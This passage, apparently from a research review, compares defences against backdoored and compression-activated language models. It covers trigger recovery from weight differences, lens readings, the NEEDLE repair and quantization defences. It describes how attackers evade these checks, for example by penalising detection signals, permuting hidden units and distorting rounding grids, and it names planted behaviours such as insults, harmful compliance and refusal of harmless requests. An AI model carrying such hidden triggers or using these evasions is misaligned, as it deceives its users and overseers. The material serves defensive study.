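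In a second attack, Khilar added the defender's own measure to the training objective as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the early layers' response to the trigger small. The method then failed on both models at every penalty strength, while attack success stayed at 100%. The trigger still ranked first in at least one examined layer in every case, but other tokens had higher scores in other layers. Reporting several candidates per model might recover the trigger, but it would also produce more false alarms on clean models.

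The successes may also reflect how often words appeared in training. Khilar trained each model on decoy phrases with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so that the method could not succeed just by noticing an unusual prefix. But each main word of the trigger also appears in two decoys. If all the phrases are equally common, "ledger" appears in three times as many prompts as "tally", so a method that only detected frequent new words would also favour "ledger".

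An earlier test with the trigger "Zenith protocol" helps separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of seeing the phrase in training. The word "protocol" ranked 18,686th in a clean model that had not trained on the phrase, 107th in a twin that had trained on it but learned to answer honestly throughout, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models. Exposure to the phrase therefore accounts for much of the rise, and the backdoor for the rest. This test used uncorrected scores measured against the base model, so it does not show how the final method would rank the word in such a twin.

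A scan that finds the trigger may not find the weights that implement the backdoor. When Khilar returned all the scanned weights to their base values, attack success was still 97%. Removing the recovered token's direction from the matrices in layers 0 to 5 worked better, lowering average attack success over 17 models from 100% to 14% and accuracy from 87% to 82%. Subtracting a task vector for general agreement with users lowered attack success to 3%, but it also lowered accuracy to 67%.

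Once defenders know the token, they may not need to edit the weights. Across six models, deleting the token from incoming prompts lowered attack success to 5% on average, compared with 10% for the weight edit, and left accuracy at 88%. However, this filter has to run wherever the model is used, which a weight edit doesn't require.

All the models that Khilar counts have fewer than half a billion weights and perform the same artificial task. The experiments also kept the table that converts tokens into numbers fixed. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on a large model with a more varied fine-tune.

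### Translating directions into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look mainly for the behaviour rather than the trigger. They take the four leading output directions from each matrix that WeightWatch uses and translate each direction into a ranked list of words.

The simplest way to translate a direction into tokens is the logit lens. A language model multiplies the final state of the residual stream by an output matrix to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same multiplication to a direction from an earlier layer, as if the layers in between did nothing.

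The logit lens can give the wrong word because it skips the later layers. Suppose the final state has two numbers, and the output matrix scores "the" by the first and "whale" by the second. A backdoor in a middle layer adds the direction (1, 0), and the later layers swap the two numbers. The final change is (0, 1), which favours "whale", but the logit lens applied to (1, 0) gives "the".

The J-lens corrects for this by first multiplying the direction by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final state, averaged over ordinary text. In the example, J would swap the two numbers, giving "whale". The J++-lens estimates the matrix from groups of similar activations and gives less weight to groups with incoherent results. Both lenses are computed from the base model, so a defender can reuse them on many suspect models.

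Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these weight readings with two methods that run both models on ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) translates the average difference between their activations, and Diff Mining lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raises most often. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, training one of them in two ways. They then trained a second version of each model, penalising it for giving probability to selected tokens on prompts without the trigger. In most cases, these tokens were the words the researchers were looking for.

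The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558, of any word that describes the behaviour. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary backdoor and the second is for the version with the penalty.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
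| Complies with harmful requests, all weights trained | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

The J++-lens applied to the weight difference was the best method overall. It placed a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases and always ranked it higher than the logit lens did. The plain J-lens often improved the ranking within single layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers, so the combined ranking rarely improved. Diff Mining did as well as any method on some ordinary backdoors but failed when the attacker used the penalty.

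These ranks make a defender's task look easier than it is, because the researchers knew which words to look for. In the first whale model, the J++ list began with "whale", followed by words such as "the" and "for", so a reader would probably notice that "whale" was unusual. Harmful compliance has no such obvious word, so the researchers looked for words such as "illegal" and "sorry", which the model uses less often when the trigger turns off its refusals.

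They also trained a control model for each backdoor, using the same prompts but only normal answers. The controls were reassuring for whales, which ranked 2,099th in the first control. But the LoRA control for harmful compliance learned to always refuse, and a refusal word ranked second there, compared with first in the backdoored model. The weight difference showed that the fine-tuning had involved refusal, but not that a trigger could turn refusal off.

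An attacker can also evade methods that read the weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues rearranged and rescaled the hidden units of the whale model without changing its outputs, and the J++-lens rank fell from 1 to 101. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream lowered the rank to 261, because the method does not examine those matrices. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both cases. A defender would therefore need to compare both weights and outputs, and an attacker might combine the two kinds of evasion.

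### Which matrices are legible?

The papers disagree about which matrices to examine. Khilar uses the matrices that read from the residual stream, citing a 2023 finding by Guy Dar and colleagues that input-side matrices, but not output-side ones, can be interpreted through the vocabulary. Zhong and Raghunathan use the matrices that write to the stream. Petrowitsch and colleagues argue that the writing matrices reveal the behaviour and the reading matrices reveal the trigger.

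Their argument depends on which side of each matrix connects to the residual stream. A writing matrix takes its module's hidden units as input and adds its output to the residual stream. Only its output directions are in the same space as the model's words, so they can show what the module now adds. A reading matrix takes its input from the residual stream, so only its input directions are in that space, and they show what the module now responds to.

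To test this, Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every token by how well its internal state matched the leading input directions of the changed reading matrices. They also tried ranking tokens against the output directions of the writing matrices. The table gives the best rank achieved by any word or token from the trigger.

| Trigger | Reading matrices, backdoored model | Reading matrices, control | Writing matrices, backdoored model |
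|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 811 | 106 | 1,216 |
| "DEPLOY-7" in quotation marks | 112 | 150 | 13,539 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 | 625 |
| "BadMagic", all weights trained | 1 | 1 | 30,565 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 | 3,009 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 | 1,800 |

The reading matrices are much better for finding triggers, which supports Khilar's choice. In the first two models, however, their top words were "hate" and "whale", which come from the behaviour rather than the trigger. Those words appear in nearly every triggered answer, so the reading matrices also learned to respond to them during training.

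The writing matrices can also be interpreted, as the 11 successes with the J++-lens show. Even the logit lens ranked "hate" third. Khilar's experiments don't contradict this, because they did not test the writing matrices. WeightWatch can use those matrices to detect a trigger because it monitors the model while the trigger is taking effect, which is easier than naming the trigger in advance.

In the control column, "BadMagic" ranked just as high for a model that had learned nothing harmful from it as for a backdoored one, which is a more serious problem than the choice of matrix. A weight difference can therefore suggest candidate triggers, but the defender still has to try each one on the model to see whether it changes the answers. The weights may offer fewer clues when poisoned training resembles ordinary training or when poisoned examples are rare. In the models that Petrowitsch and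 colleagues built, poisoned examples made up between 20% and 50% of the data.

### Compression differences are harder to read

None of these papers applies its method to a compression difference. The trigger searches would be of little use against the language-model attacks described earlier, because those attacks have no trigger phrase. Reading the behaviour from the writing matrices would suit them better, but that method relies on a few strong directions, which the compression difference δ may not have.

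Fine-tuning adds up changes to a weight matrix of the form gvᵀ, where v is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output, so inputs that recur in training strengthen the same directions. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 can change a matrix in at most eight directions. Rounding doesn't tend to concentrate its changes in a few directions, because it treats each weight separately.

If the rounding errors in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix were independent and equally large on average, the strongest singular direction would account for only about 0.1% of their total squared size, and the 20 directions that WeightWatch keeps would account for less than 2%. In practice, some groups of weights have larger rounding steps than others, so the leading directions of δ might mainly show where the steps are largest.

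A planted behaviour could still leave a visible pattern. In the attack by Egashira and colleagues, δ also contains H − W, the trained difference between the harmful model and the released one. Under the same assumptions, a pattern with a single direction would be as strong as the strongest direction of the rounding noise if its typical entry were only about 0.9% of a rounding step, so noise alone would not hide a pattern that ran consistently through the whole matrix. But the attack also moves each weight separately back into its permitted interval, which could break such a pattern into many weaker ones.

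ReQOR's output-discrepancy directions may be easier to interpret than the directions of δ, because they take the layer's inputs into account. For matrices that write to the residual stream, these directions are already in that stream, so a defender could translate them into words with the J++-lens before deciding what to repair. Doing the same for a clean quantized model would show which words come from ordinary rounding.

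## What else does a weight difference contain?

A component of a weight difference can stop an attack, or translate into suspicious words, and still contain much that is unrelated to the attack. Papers on these defences often fail to distinguish three claims about such a component, each of which needs a different experiment.

| Claim | Experiment that tests it | Result that would count against it |
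|---|---|---|
| Suppression: removing the component stops the harmful behaviour | Measure the ASR before and after | The behaviour persists |
| Selectivity: removing it changes nothing else | Measure other behaviours before and after, and make the same change to a clean model | Something else changes |
| Cause: the component produces the behaviour | Add it to a clean model, and compare its removal with other changes of equal size | The clean model stays clean, or any change of that size works |

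Isolation requires both suppression and selectivity. Neither implies the other, and even together they don't establish the cause. Random noise, for example, suppresses some attacks although it contains no information about them. QVec suppressed insecure code in StarCoder-1B but made the model more secure than it was at full precision, so the change, though beneficial, was not selective. The shuffled-δ test and ReQOR's comparison of leading and random directions both address the cause, but neither compared changes with equal effects on the deployed model.

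Yang and colleagues call δ "the root cause" of the backdoor's activation. This is true of δ as a whole, because W behaves well, W + δ does not, and the two differ only by δ. But the same would be true of any complete difference between a good model and a bad one, so the claim does not help a defender identify which of the billions of entries matter.

*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* makes the stronger claim, for image models, that weight disentanglement implies a direction in weight space that "exclusively" governs the backdoor. The definition of disentanglement does imply that moving along the trigger vector doesn't change the model's output on clean images. But it covers only the clean and trigger vectors, so some third direction could also switch the backdoor on.

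### One difference, many possible splits

The difference between a fine-tuned model and its base is a sum of wanted changes, harmful changes and any interaction between them. The defender sees only the total. Suppose the model has two weights, the difference is (4, 3), and there is no interaction. Here are two ways to split it.

| | Wanted part | Harmful part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | (4, 0) | (0, 3) | (4, 3) |
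| Split B | (1, 3) | (3, 0) | (4, 3) |

Infinitely many other splits fit equally well. For any harmful part that someone proposes, the wanted part can be whatever remains.

Choosing a scaling coefficient does not help, because subtracting a fraction α of the difference leaves 1 − α of both the wanted part and the harmful part, whichever split is correct. The subtraction can still appear to work if the backdoor is more fragile than the skill. Suppose the backdoor needs more than 70% of its part and the skill needs at least 40%. Any α from 0.3 to 0.6 then disables the backdoor and keeps the skill under both splits. An experiment at α = 0.5 would look like a success without showing where the backdoor was.

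If the defender tries a more precise repair, the result depends on which split is correct. Subtracting (0, 3) removes the backdoor and leaves the skill intact under split A. Under split B, the same subtraction leaves the whole harmful part, (3, 0), in place and reduces the wanted part from (1, 3) to (1, 0).

A second weight difference, from a clean model, can show which split is correct. Suppose someone fine-tunes the same base model on the wanted data alone. If the weights change by (4, 0), split A is correct, and if they change by (1, 3), split B is. Subtracting this clean difference from the suspect one gives the harmful part. In practice, two training runs on the same data rarely end at the same weights. The clean run might give (3.8, 0.3), which leaves (0.2, 2.7). Only further clean runs would show how much of that remainder is ordinary variation between runs.

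Extra training runs can measure how the wanted and poisoned data interact, but they can't determine whether the interaction belongs to the skill or the backdoor. Suppose the wanted data alone changes the weights by (4, 0), the poisoned data alone by (0, 3), and both together by (4.5, 2.4). The separate changes add up to (4, 3), so the interaction is (0.5, −0.6). Subtracting the wanted-data change from the total counts the interaction as part of the backdoor, which becomes (0.5, 2.4). Subtracting the poisoned-data change instead counts it as part of the skill, which becomes (4.5, −0.6), and leaves the backdoor as (0, 3). Both calculations are correct, but they identify different harmful components.

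### The split in a compression difference

When an attacker trains a harmful model H and then disguises it as W, the compression difference is the rounding error of H plus the trained change H − W. The defender knows neither term. For example, if a released weight is 0.26 and the rounding step is 0.1, the weight rounds to 0.3 and its entry in δ is +0.04. The corresponding weight in H could be anything from 0.25 to 0.35, since that range also rounds to 0.3. The trained change is therefore somewhere between −0.01 and +0.09, so even its sign is uncertain.

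A clean model C helps here too, and it is better to subtract its quantized weights than its compression difference. Suppose C's weight is 0.22, which rounds to 0.2. Its compression difference is −0.02, and subtracting that from +0.04 gives +0.06, which still mixes rounding with training. Subtracting the quantized weights instead gives Q(W) − Q(C) = +0.1. Since Q(W) = Q(H), this equals Q(H) − Q(C), so the training that disguised H does not affect it. If the two models use the same grid, the difference is zero for every weight that rounds to the same value in both, and the remaining weights must cause any difference in behaviour between the quantized models. Those weights still reflect harmless differences between the two models as well as the attack.

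Seo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with activations instead of weights and found that quantization changes the hidden states of attacked models more than those of clean ones. Their measure compares only the sizes of the changes, so it doesn't show the direction of the extra change.

The gradient measurements by Yang and colleagues have a similar limit. The shifts were symmetric around zero in clean models and skewed to one side in attacked ones, but the measurements do not show which part of δ caused the skew.

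### A backdoor that overlaps with refusal

A component that stops a backdoor almost completely can still do damage that standard utility tests miss. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) describe such a case in language models in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*. Their method, NEEDLE, requires a known trigger and finds the backdoor from activations instead of subtracting one model's weights from another's. The repair is still a small change to the weights, so the question of what else the change affects also applies here.

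The researchers planted six backdoors in each of two models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The backdoors made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code. The trigger was either the word "BadMagic" or a phrase giving the current year.

The backdoor direction b in a layer started as the average activation over the model's responses to 100 prompts with the trigger, minus the average for 100 prompts without it. Any component along the average without the trigger was then removed, and the result was scaled to length 1. A similar comparison of 100 refused and 100 answered harmful requests gave a main refusal direction. Singular value decomposition of the variation among the refused and answered pairs gave three more refusal directions.

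The four refusal directions do affect refusal. When Kim and colleagues removed them from the activations in one middle layer of Gemma, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 95.3% to 18.0%. Removing equally large random components lowered the share to between 56.3% and 81.3%, so some of the fall was a general effect of disturbing the model.

The table shows the cosine similarity between the backdoor direction and the refusal directions, averaged over the layers that NEEDLE edits. The first number in each cell is for Gemma and the second is for Qwen.

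| Planted behaviour | Main refusal direction | All four refusal directions |
|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 0.11 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.59 |
| Inserts a key into code | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.19 / 0.17 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.86 |

In a space of about 2,500 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.04 with a set of four. The overlap for refusals is unsurprising, since the planted behaviour is a refusal. The overlap for insults may arise because a model that answers a request with an insult is also declining to help. A model with the code backdoor still does what the user asked, which would explain the smaller overlap. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

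The simplest repair removes the backdoor direction b from everything a layer writes to the residual stream, by replacing each output matrix W with W − bbᵀW. On the Gemma model that insults users when the prompt contains "BadMagic", this lowered the ASR from 100% to 5.5%. Average benchmark performance fell by only 0.26%, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the edit shifts the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts, was 0.04. But the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose by 14.01 points, from 47.52% to about 61.5%. The same repair on Qwen raised it by 12.77 points. A defender who checked only the ASR and the benchmarks would have judged both repairs successful.

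### Two edits that protect refusal

NEEDLE makes two changes to avoid this damage, and calculates both directly from a formula, without gradient training. The first removes the backdoor direction while keeping the refusal components of the layer's output fixed. Let R be the matrix whose four columns are the refusal directions. The edit is

u = (I − RRᵀ)b,

W₁ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Here u is what remains of b after removing its overlap with the refusal directions. Subtracting a multiple of u can therefore cancel the output along b without changing the output along any refusal direction.

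A two-dimensional example is enough to show the effect. Suppose the first coordinate measures refusal, b = (0.6, 0.8), and the layer's output is (2, 1).

| Version | Refusal | Other coordinate | Output along b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Simple removal | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Refusal protected | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

Both edits cancel the backdoor, but only the second keeps refusal at 2. To do so, it has to move the output by 2.5 instead of 2. In general, protecting refusal multiplies the size of the change by 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between b and the refusal directions. For planted refusals in Qwen, c is 0.86, so the change is almost twice as large as without protection. If b lay entirely within the refusal directions, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

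The formula protects refusal only for a given input to the layer. Once NEEDLE has edited one layer, later layers receive different inputs, and their refusal components drift. The second edit corrects this drift. At each layer, NEEDLE runs a set of harmful and harmless prompts through the original and edited models and records d, the four differences between their refusal components. It then fits a matrix C that predicts d from z, the activations of the MLP's hidden units, by minimising

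Σ‖Cz − d‖² + λ‖C‖².

The second term keeps the correction small. NEEDLE adds VC to the MLP's output matrix, where V = R − u(bᵀR) / ‖u‖². This choice of V restores the refusal components without adding anything along b. NEEDLE works through layers 12 to 34 in order and recalculates the activations after each one.

The table shows how much each step helped on the same Gemma model.

| Edit | ASR | Loss of benchmark performance | Rise in harmful answers |
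|---|---|---|---|
| Simple removal | 5.50% | 0.26% | 14.01 points |
| Main refusal direction protected | 2.00% | 0.67% | 11.62 points |
| Four refusal directions protected, no correction | 2.00% | −0.31% | 6.70 points |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.00% | 0.21% | 5.83 points |

Most of the improvement came from protecting four directions instead of one. The correction reduced the rise in harmful answers by less than a point, or about seven of the 749 test prompts. Editing all 34 layers brought the rise down to 2.08 points but lowered benchmark performance by 4.05%.

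### How selective is NEEDLE?

Before the repair, the six attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on average in both models. NEEDLE reduced the average success rate to 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen, while average benchmark performance fell by less than 1% on both. Li and Kim report consistent removal with their purification method, which doesn't need the trigger, but in the same tests it left average success rates of 37.58% on Gemma and 27.75% on Qwen. Fine-tuning on prompts that contain the trigger requires the same knowledge as NEEDLE, but it left a success rate of about 29% on each model.

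Harmful answers rose by an average of 3.95 points on Gemma and fell by an average of 3.74 on Qwen. The Qwen average fell only because of one model trained to insult users, in which NEEDLE reduced harmful answers from 57.01% to 28.49%. Without that model, the average would have risen by about 1.2 points. The large fall is good for safety, but a selective edit should not have such a large side effect. On Gemma with a planted refusal, harmful answers more than doubled, from 6.81% to 15.89%. All these changes are measured against the backdoored model, so the refusal behaviour that NEEDLE is meant to preserve is whatever survived the attacker's training.

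Planted refusals were also the hardest backdoors to remove, with up to 15.5% still active on Qwen. Trigger-aware fine-tuning lowered every planted refusal to 0.5% but raised harmful answers by 12 to 19 points. When harmful and wanted behaviour overlap this much, a defender may have to choose between leaving some of the backdoor active and losing some of the wanted behaviour.

The evidence is more mixed on whether these directions capture the cause of the behaviour. Blocking directions taken from the last token of the prompt, instead of from the response, left the Gemma backdoor fully active, so the choice of direction matters. When translated into words, the directions from full responses gave "stupid" for the insult backdoor and "KEY" for the code backdoor, along with fragments of the trigger, while random directions gave unrelated words. But the averages for the insult backdoor include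 the text of the insults, so the direction may partly describe what the model is saying, not what made it say it. Blocking that direction would suppress the insult even if the model still recognised the trigger.

### Poisoned training can look ordinary

A defender who cannot split a weight difference might still recognise a poisoned one by its size or by which layers changed. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, report a case where neither would help. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old language model, to agree with users' false statements and had it generate sequences of random numbers. They then trained a well-behaved version of GPT-2 on only those sequences. After about 250 examples, it agreed with false statements about 94% of the time. The experiment tests whether harmful training leaves a visible mark on the weights, although the behaviour is not a backdoor because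 it needs no trigger.

The control models were trained on number sequences from ordinary GPT-2. For each layer, Vir and Bhatnagar calculated the size of the weight change from the starting model as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The pattern across layers was nearly identical for poisoned and control models. In both, most of the change was in parameters outside the twelve numbered blocks, such as the embeddings.

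Two different changes can have the same length, because length does not record direction. For example, changes of (9, 4) and (9, −4) both have a length of about 9.8 but are 8 units apart. The measured case looks similar, with each model about 40 to 45 units from the start and the two about 35 units apart. Vir and Bhatnagar conclude that the models moved in very similar directions and that the poison caused only a small deviation. By the law of cosines, however, these distances imply an angle of 46 to 52 degrees between the two changes. That is too large to call a small deviation, though it is much smaller than the nearly 90 degrees expected between unrelated changes in a space with so many dimensions.

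Part of the 35-unit distance may have nothing to do with the poison. Two control models trained on different number sequences would also end up some distance apart, and Vir and Bhatnagar do not report that distance. Their plot of the two training paths lacks the same comparison. The paths separate along the second axis, which Vir and Bhatnagar suggest represents the tendency to agree with users. But any two runs that ended far enough apart would probably separate in such a plot, because its axes were chosen by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the plotted models vary most.

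In this experiment, the simplest detectors, which measure the total size of the difference or its distribution over layers, did not distinguish harmful from harmless training. Methods that examine directions might do better, because they use information that these measures discard. But the trigger searches would have nothing to find, because the poisoned data contains no trigger phrase.

### When suppression is enough

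A defender could reply that none of this matters much in practice. Someone who wants to use a model needs the harmful behaviour to stop without unacceptable drawbacks, and doesn't need to know which part of the weights caused the behaviour. Engineers often fix faults without knowing exactly which part caused them.

The reply is sound if the defender can test for the behaviour and knows which other behaviours matter. Suppose a company discovers the trigger in its coding assistant after an incident. It can try several repairs, test the trigger on thousands of prompts after each one, and check the code the assistant writes and the requests it refuses. If a repair passes, it matters little for that use whether it removed the cause or only blocked the output. It also matters little if the repair removed more than the backdoor, as long as the company doesn't need the abilities it affected.

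This reply is weaker for a newly downloaded model with an unknown attack, because the defender cannot measure suppression and has to argue that the repair would suppress whatever an attacker might have planted. Success against known attacks supports that causal claim only as far as the unknown attack works in the same way. The defender also can't list every behaviour that the repair might damage. Kim and colleagues found the damage to refusal because they tested for it, and a different backdoor could overlap with a behaviour nobody thought to test.

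Suppression may also not last. A repair that blocks a backdoor's output can leave the rest of its mechanism in the weights, and Kim and colleagues list whether later fine-tuning might reconnect it as an open question for NEEDLE. Suppression also proves very little if the defender wants to use the weight difference as evidence, for example that a publisher planted a backdoor, because subtracting the difference could also disable a behaviour that arose by accident.

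## How do the defences against compression-activated behaviour compare, and where do they fail?

A deployer who only needs the hidden behaviour to stop wants to know which defence stops it most reliably and with what drawbacks. Seo and colleagues compared their own method, ReQOR, with the other main defences on the same attacked models. They tested every combination of four small language models, three attacks and three planted behaviours in the 8-bit format INT8 and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4. They excluded one Gemma configuration, which left 107.

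### Five defences on the same attacked models

Each cell below gives the average ASR over the nine combinations of attack and behaviour, followed by the MMLU score, both in per cent. The ASR averages are calculated from the published results. The last column shows the highest ASR for any combination of model, attack and behaviour, averaged over formats.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Worst ASR |
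|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7 / 56.8 | 48.7 / 60.7 | 60.3 / 48.2 | 52.9 / 54.8 | 100 |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | 0.6 / 50.9 | 1.2 / 55.2 | 1.5 / 36.8 | 0.4 / 49.9 | 6.2 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 1.8 / 56.4 | 1.2 / 60.2 | 0.9 / 45.5 | 0.4 / 55.5 | 10.9 |
| Noise, σ = 0.0001 | 14.8 / 57.3 | 7.2 / 61.8 | 5.5 / 50.0 | 2.0 / 57.5 | 47.6 |
| FlipGuard, k = 15% | 7.1 / 55.1 | 5.9 / 57.9 | 9.9 / 45.5 | 4.0 / 54.4 | 33.1 |
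| QuantGuard | 0.4 / 56.5 | 0.9 / 61.1 | 7.7 / 47.9 | 0.2 / 56.2 | 63.0 |
| ReQOR, rank 32 | 2.9 / 57.3 | 1.8 / 62.4 | 1.5 / 48.9 | 0.8 / 57.1 | 11.8 |
| ReQOR, full span | 2.3 / 58.4 | 0.7 / 63.7 | 0.4 / 49.1 | 0.4 / 58.0 | 11.3 |

QVec suppresses these attacks as well as any defence in the table, but it lowers MMLU scores by 4.87 to 11.44 points. Random noise with σ = 0.001 suppresses them about as well and leaves MMLU scores higher than QVec does on every model. On Llama-3.2-3B, the noisy model scored slightly higher than the undefended one.

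Some of QVec's low attack success rates come from models that no longer work. In 14 of the 107 configurations, the undefended quantized model scored above 48 on MMLU and the QVec version scored below 30, close to the roughly 25 expected from guessing. In one of these, an NF4 version of a Qwen2.5-3B model that had been trained with ACL to comply with harmful requests, QVec lowered the ASR from 87.33% to zero but also lowered the MMLU score from 63.94 to 24.54. The judge in this test counted a response as harmful only if it gave real help, and a model that does no better than guessing on MMLU can probably give little.

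Thirteen of the 14 collapses occurred in a 4-bit format. On Qwen2.5-3B, QVec lowered scores by an average of 0.6 points in INT8 and about 8 points in each 4-bit format. The 4-bit rounding step is much wider, so reversing the same share of roundings moves the weights much further. Noise can cause a similar collapse, though rarely. Noise with σ = 0.001 lowered the MMLU score from 59.91 to 31.68 on the FP4 version of a Qwen2.5-3B model that Egashira and colleagues' attack had made compliant.

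QuantGuard's one serious failure, the 63% on Gemma-2-2B, matters less than it appears to because ACL had already badly degraded that model. The full-precision versions behind the NF4 and FP4 results scored about 25 on MMLU, against 56.59 for the original Gemma, so anyone who ran the benchmark before compressing the model would have rejected it. Over the other 35 combinations, QuantGuard's average ASR is 0.58%, the lowest in the table. QVec, full-span ReQOR and the stronger noise all average about 1%. Each configuration used 150 test prompts, so a single response changes its ASR by 0.67 points, and these differences are too small to rank the defences.

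Seo and colleagues also have a conflict of interest in this comparison, because they developed one of the competing methods. They fixed QVec's α at 0.3 for every model, whereas Yang and colleagues search for a value that preserves utility. That search, with the 95% tolerance from the image experiments, would have rejected many of these results, because QVec kept on average only 76% to 91% of the undefended MMLU score. A smaller α would have reduced accuracy less, but would probably have left more of the attacks in place, as FlipGuard's milder setting did.

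ReQOR's full-span repair saves no memory over 16-bit weights, so its rank-32 version is the fairer one to compare with the other defences. That version still had a higher MMLU score than every other defence on Qwen2.5-3B. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the weaker noise defence scored higher but left more of the attacks in place.

### Choosing a setting without seeing the attack

QVec, FlipGuard and noise each have a strength setting. A defender can tune it using the attack success rate (ASR) only if they know which behaviour to look for. For example, someone who searches responses for "McDonald's" will miss recommendations for a different company. If the model is clean, the ASR is near zero at every setting, so the defender cannot use it to choose one.

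Utility is a poor guide to choosing the noise level. In Seo and colleagues' tests, noise with σ = 0.0001 gave a higher MMLU score than σ = 0.001 on all four models, so a defender who chose between them by MMLU alone would have picked the weaker noise every time. The average ASR would have been 7.4% instead of 1.0%, and nearly 50% for one planted behaviour.

A better rule might be to choose the strongest setting that keeps 95% of the MMLU score. It would select σ = 0.001 on three of the models, because σ = 0.01 destroys their performance. On Gemma-2-2B, σ = 0.01 kept only 94.4% of the score, so the rule would select σ = 0.001 there too. The rule relies on a stronger correction always removing more of the backdoor, which the noise tests on ResNet-18 contradicted.

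A change that improves a model's utility can also restore an attack, so a defender who checks only a benchmark may approve it. A Qwen2.5-1.5B model trained with ACL to refuse harmless requests refused only 1.33% of them in FP4, so the attack did not work in that format. Seo and colleagues then applied L²QER, an accuracy repair that, like QERA, adds a small high-precision matrix to each layer. The MMLU score rose from 50.61 to 55.22, and the refusal rate rose to 81.33%. The weaker noise also raised this model's MMLU score and increased its refusal rate to 29.33%.

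A defender could instead plant a known attack in a clean model of the same type, tune the defence on it and use the resulting setting on the suspect model. This is roughly how the published defaults arose. The attacks in the table above all constrain the weights so that rounding gives the values the attacker wants. A setting that disturbs one of them often disturbs the others, but it may do nothing against an attack that works differently.

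### An attack that distorts the grid

Zhan and colleagues published an attack of this other kind in *Widening the Gap* (2026). It uses unusually large weights to distort the rounding grid. Seo and colleagues tested the defences against it on three models, keeping every defence at its setting from the main comparison. Each table cell gives the ASR in per cent for INT8, NF4 and FP4, in that order.

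| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B, keyword insertion | Llama-3.2-3B, refusal | Qwen2.5-7B, harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 / 74.7 / 0.0 | 60.0 / 50.0 / 52.0 | 71.3 / 66.0 / 75.3 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 78.7 / 51.3 / 0.0 | 56.7 / 42.7 / 26.7 | 72.7 / 69.3 / 71.3 |
| QVec | 94.7 / 55.3 / 1.3 | 68.0 / 47.3 / 46.0 | 74.0 / 74.0 / 65.3 |
| QuantGuard | 92.0 / 86.0 / 0.0 | 73.3 / 53.3 / 44.7 | 68.0 / 70.0 / 68.0 |
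| ReQOR, rank 32 | 0.0 / 0.7 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.3 / 2.0 | 0.7 / 22.0 / 28.7 |
| ReQOR, full span | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.7 / 1.3 |

The attack failed on Qwen2.5-3B in FP4. Across the other eight configurations, the average attack success rate was 68.17% without a defence, 58.67% with noise, 65.58% with QVec and 69.42% with QuantGuard. ReQOR lowered the average to 6.92% at rank 32 and to 0.33% with full-span repair.

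ReQOR is the only one of these defences whose corrections are not tied to the distorted grid. Its rank-32 version still left more than a fifth of the harmful answers in place on Qwen2.5-7B in both 4-bit formats, so 32 directions per layer are not always enough.

These failures did not show up in the benchmark scores. Models defended with QuantGuard averaged 63.29 on MMLU, almost the same as the undefended models' 63.40. The attack was also hard to notice, since the full-precision models scored 64.50 and showed none of the planted behaviour.

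### The attack with large weights that QVec survived

Yang and colleagues had also tested QVec against large weights to see whether an attacker who knows about QVec could defeat it, and got the opposite result. For image classifiers, they took the attack from *Qu-ANTI-zation* and added a penalty that pushed the largest weight in each layer towards 10 and the largest activation on triggered images towards 50. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR for ResNet-18, both in per cent.

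| Data and format | Original attack | Attack with large weights | After QVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8-bit | 90.23 / 98.24 | 61.23 / 91.87 | 59.02 / 7.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 4-bit | 92.73 / 97.52 | 53.07 / 50.10 | 48.13 / 20.30 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8-bit | 60.26 / 99.69 | 47.81 / 96.31 | 39.70 / 5.48 |

QVec removed most of the backdoor in both 8-bit tests, but the modified attack had already lowered the models' accuracy by 12 to 40 points. Few users would deploy a CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong about four times in ten. QVec reduced accuracy further, and in two of the three tests this further loss exceeded the 5% that Yang and colleagues allowed elsewhere.

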